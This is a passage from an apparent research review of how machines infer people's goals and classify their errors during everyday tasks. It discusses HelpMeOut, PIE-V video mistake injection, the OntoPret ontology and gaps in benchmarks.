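In several of the categories it missed most often, a different goal would best explain the action. For example, someone who takes the jam may want jam rather than have taken it by mistake. An observer who did not know the task would be right to hesitate, but HelpMeOut counts hesitation as a missed error.

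### When the observer already knows the task

In HelpMeOut, as in the clinical tests of everyday action, the task is known in advance. The monitor therefore never has to distinguish a wrong action from a wrong guess about the goal. In the joint posterior over goals and errors, the goal is largely fixed, and the monitor estimates only the error.

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a person wants butter on their toast and a 30 per cent chance that they want jam. People who want butter take the jam by mistake 2 per cent of the time, and people who want jam always take it. (These figures are invented.) If the person spreads jam, the probability that they wanted butter and made an error is

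$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.02}{0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.30 \times 1} \approx 0.04$$

If the robot knew for certain that the person wanted butter, the probability of an error would be 1. A monitor that performs well in HelpMeOut could therefore interrupt people constantly in a home where it has to guess the task.

The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* assumes the opposite, that unexpected behaviour means a new goal. It would treat the jam as a change of plan, while a HelpMeOut monitor should report a substitution, and neither system compares the two explanations.

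The episodes also leave out some of the most informative errors. Every action has to be physically possible, so nobody tries to pour from a kettle they forgot to fill, and the set could not include the woman who tries the door of a locked shed without a key. The text also omits hesitation and gaze. The correct episodes lack much of the harmless redundancy of real behaviour. The simulated people finish one subgoal before starting the next, whereas a real cook may wipe the counter while the toast is in the toaster. A monitor would therefore probably raise even more false alarms in a real home.

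### Mistakes added to video

Real recordings could supply some of what the text leaves out, but natural errors are hard to capture on video. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) describe PIE-V, a method for adding mistakes to existing videos of people doing tasks correctly. They added 102 mistakes and 27 corrections to 50 first-person recordings of 17 tasks, including cooking and bicycle repair.

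A planning program first decides where each mistake goes and what kind it is. A language model rewrites the list of steps, another checks that the result makes sense, and video generators produce new clips to replace the affected parts.

PIE-V has five kinds of mistake. Loginova and Keller associate missing steps with lapses, and steps done wrongly with slips. They link swapped steps to both sequencing slips and planning, and replaced and added steps to a mixture of causes. As in HelpMeOut, the categories describe changes to the sequence, and the cause is an interpretation. Both methods also make omissions more likely later in a task. In PIE-V, omissions rise from 10 per cent of mistakes in the first third of the task, measured by effort, to 25 per cent in the last third, before adjustments for what each task allows. A detector trained on either set would learn this pattern, but its success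 would not show that people behave this way, because the researchers chose the pattern in advance.

A substitution can easily look like a different goal. In one example, the original cook gets a cucumber from the refrigerator. In the altered version, the cook gets a bell pepper instead, and the program changes the later steps to match, so the cook washes the pepper, chops it and puts it in the bowl. An observer who does not know the recipe sees someone competently preparing a pepper.

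Loginova and Keller tested the quality of the mistakes, not whether a program could find them. Five annotators compared correct and altered versions with the mistakes already marked. For the best version of PIE-V, they judged a marked change to be a real mistake with consequences for the task 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the same language model invented mistakes without the planning program. They also rated how naturally a person might make each mistake, on a scale from 1 to 5. PIE-V averaged 3.41, slightly below three of the four sets of recorded mistakes they rated.

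The ratings of those recorded mistakes may matter more for goal inference. Raters judged 51 to 74 per cent of them to be real mistakes, depending on the set. In the lowest-rated set, raters judged a labelled "mistake" to be an acceptable way of doing the task about half the time. A program trained to reproduce such labels would learn to treat harmless variation as error, much as the re-planner does.

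Definitions of errors also vary between datasets. In their review *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), Bacharidis and Argyros separate mistakes in the order of steps from mistakes in how a person performs a step, and find that researchers define the second group in different ways. A system that scores well at naming errors in one dataset may therefore not do so in another.

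### Reason's scheme in a robot's vocabulary

Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) designed *OntoPret* to help machines interpret the behaviour of the people they work with. It is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories with rules that a program can use to draw conclusions. It starts from psychological causes, drawing on Reason's division into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations.

The ontology sorts behaviour into three classes that cannot overlap: task-oriented behaviour, deviation and deception. It does not contain the four categories above. One of its rules is that a deviation always contradicts what the observer expected, so a program can conclude that something unexpected has happened, but not why.

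In the main example, a worker skips a bin while collecting parts for a kit with a robot. Ellis and colleagues say that the worker may have forgotten the part, wrongly believed that this kit did not need it, or skipped it on purpose to save time. The robot should check the kit, consider whether the omission was accidental, and then fetch the part, remind the worker or report a safety risk. The three explanations fall into the same class, so the robot would need another program to choose between them.

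OntoPret also has difficulty with faulty plans. Someone who follows one is still working on the task, but OntoPret's classes are strictly separate, so it cannot class the same behaviour as both task-oriented and a deviation. Ellis and colleagues worked through the kit example and one about bluffing in poker, but they report no experiment. They acknowledge that the ontology still needs data and a reasoning program before a robot could use it.

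### Scoring the goal and the error together

As of October 2026, no benchmark appears to test whether a machine can identify both a person's goal and the kind of error they made. The 2021 experiments measured both abilities in people, but no machine has been given an equivalent test. Two projects that use video of accidents and failures cover parts of the problem. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) tests whether a program can find the moment when an intentional action becomes unintentional. In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) train a program to predict the goal behind such an action. Neither project appears to test whether the program can classify the failure as a slip, a lapse or a planning mistake.

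HelpMeOut's generator could supply such a test. If the monitor no longer received the name of the task, it would have to consider 50 tasks, each with no error or one of nine kinds, for a total of 500 combinations even if the person makes at most one error. The test would also need pairs of episodes with identical actions but different goals, such as one person who wants jam and another who takes it by mistake. A monitor that gave the same confident answer to both would be wrong about one of them. Scoring the probabilities it assigns would be fairer, because the two episodes may be impossible to tell apart when the person picks up the jam.

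Testing a monitor on real people would require someone to establish each person's true goal and error. Spoken commentary could provide some of the evidence. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, a language model used players' commentary and the surrounding events to label the purpose of their actions, and the researchers reviewed the labels. A test could give the commentary to the people who write the answer key and show the monitor only the actions.
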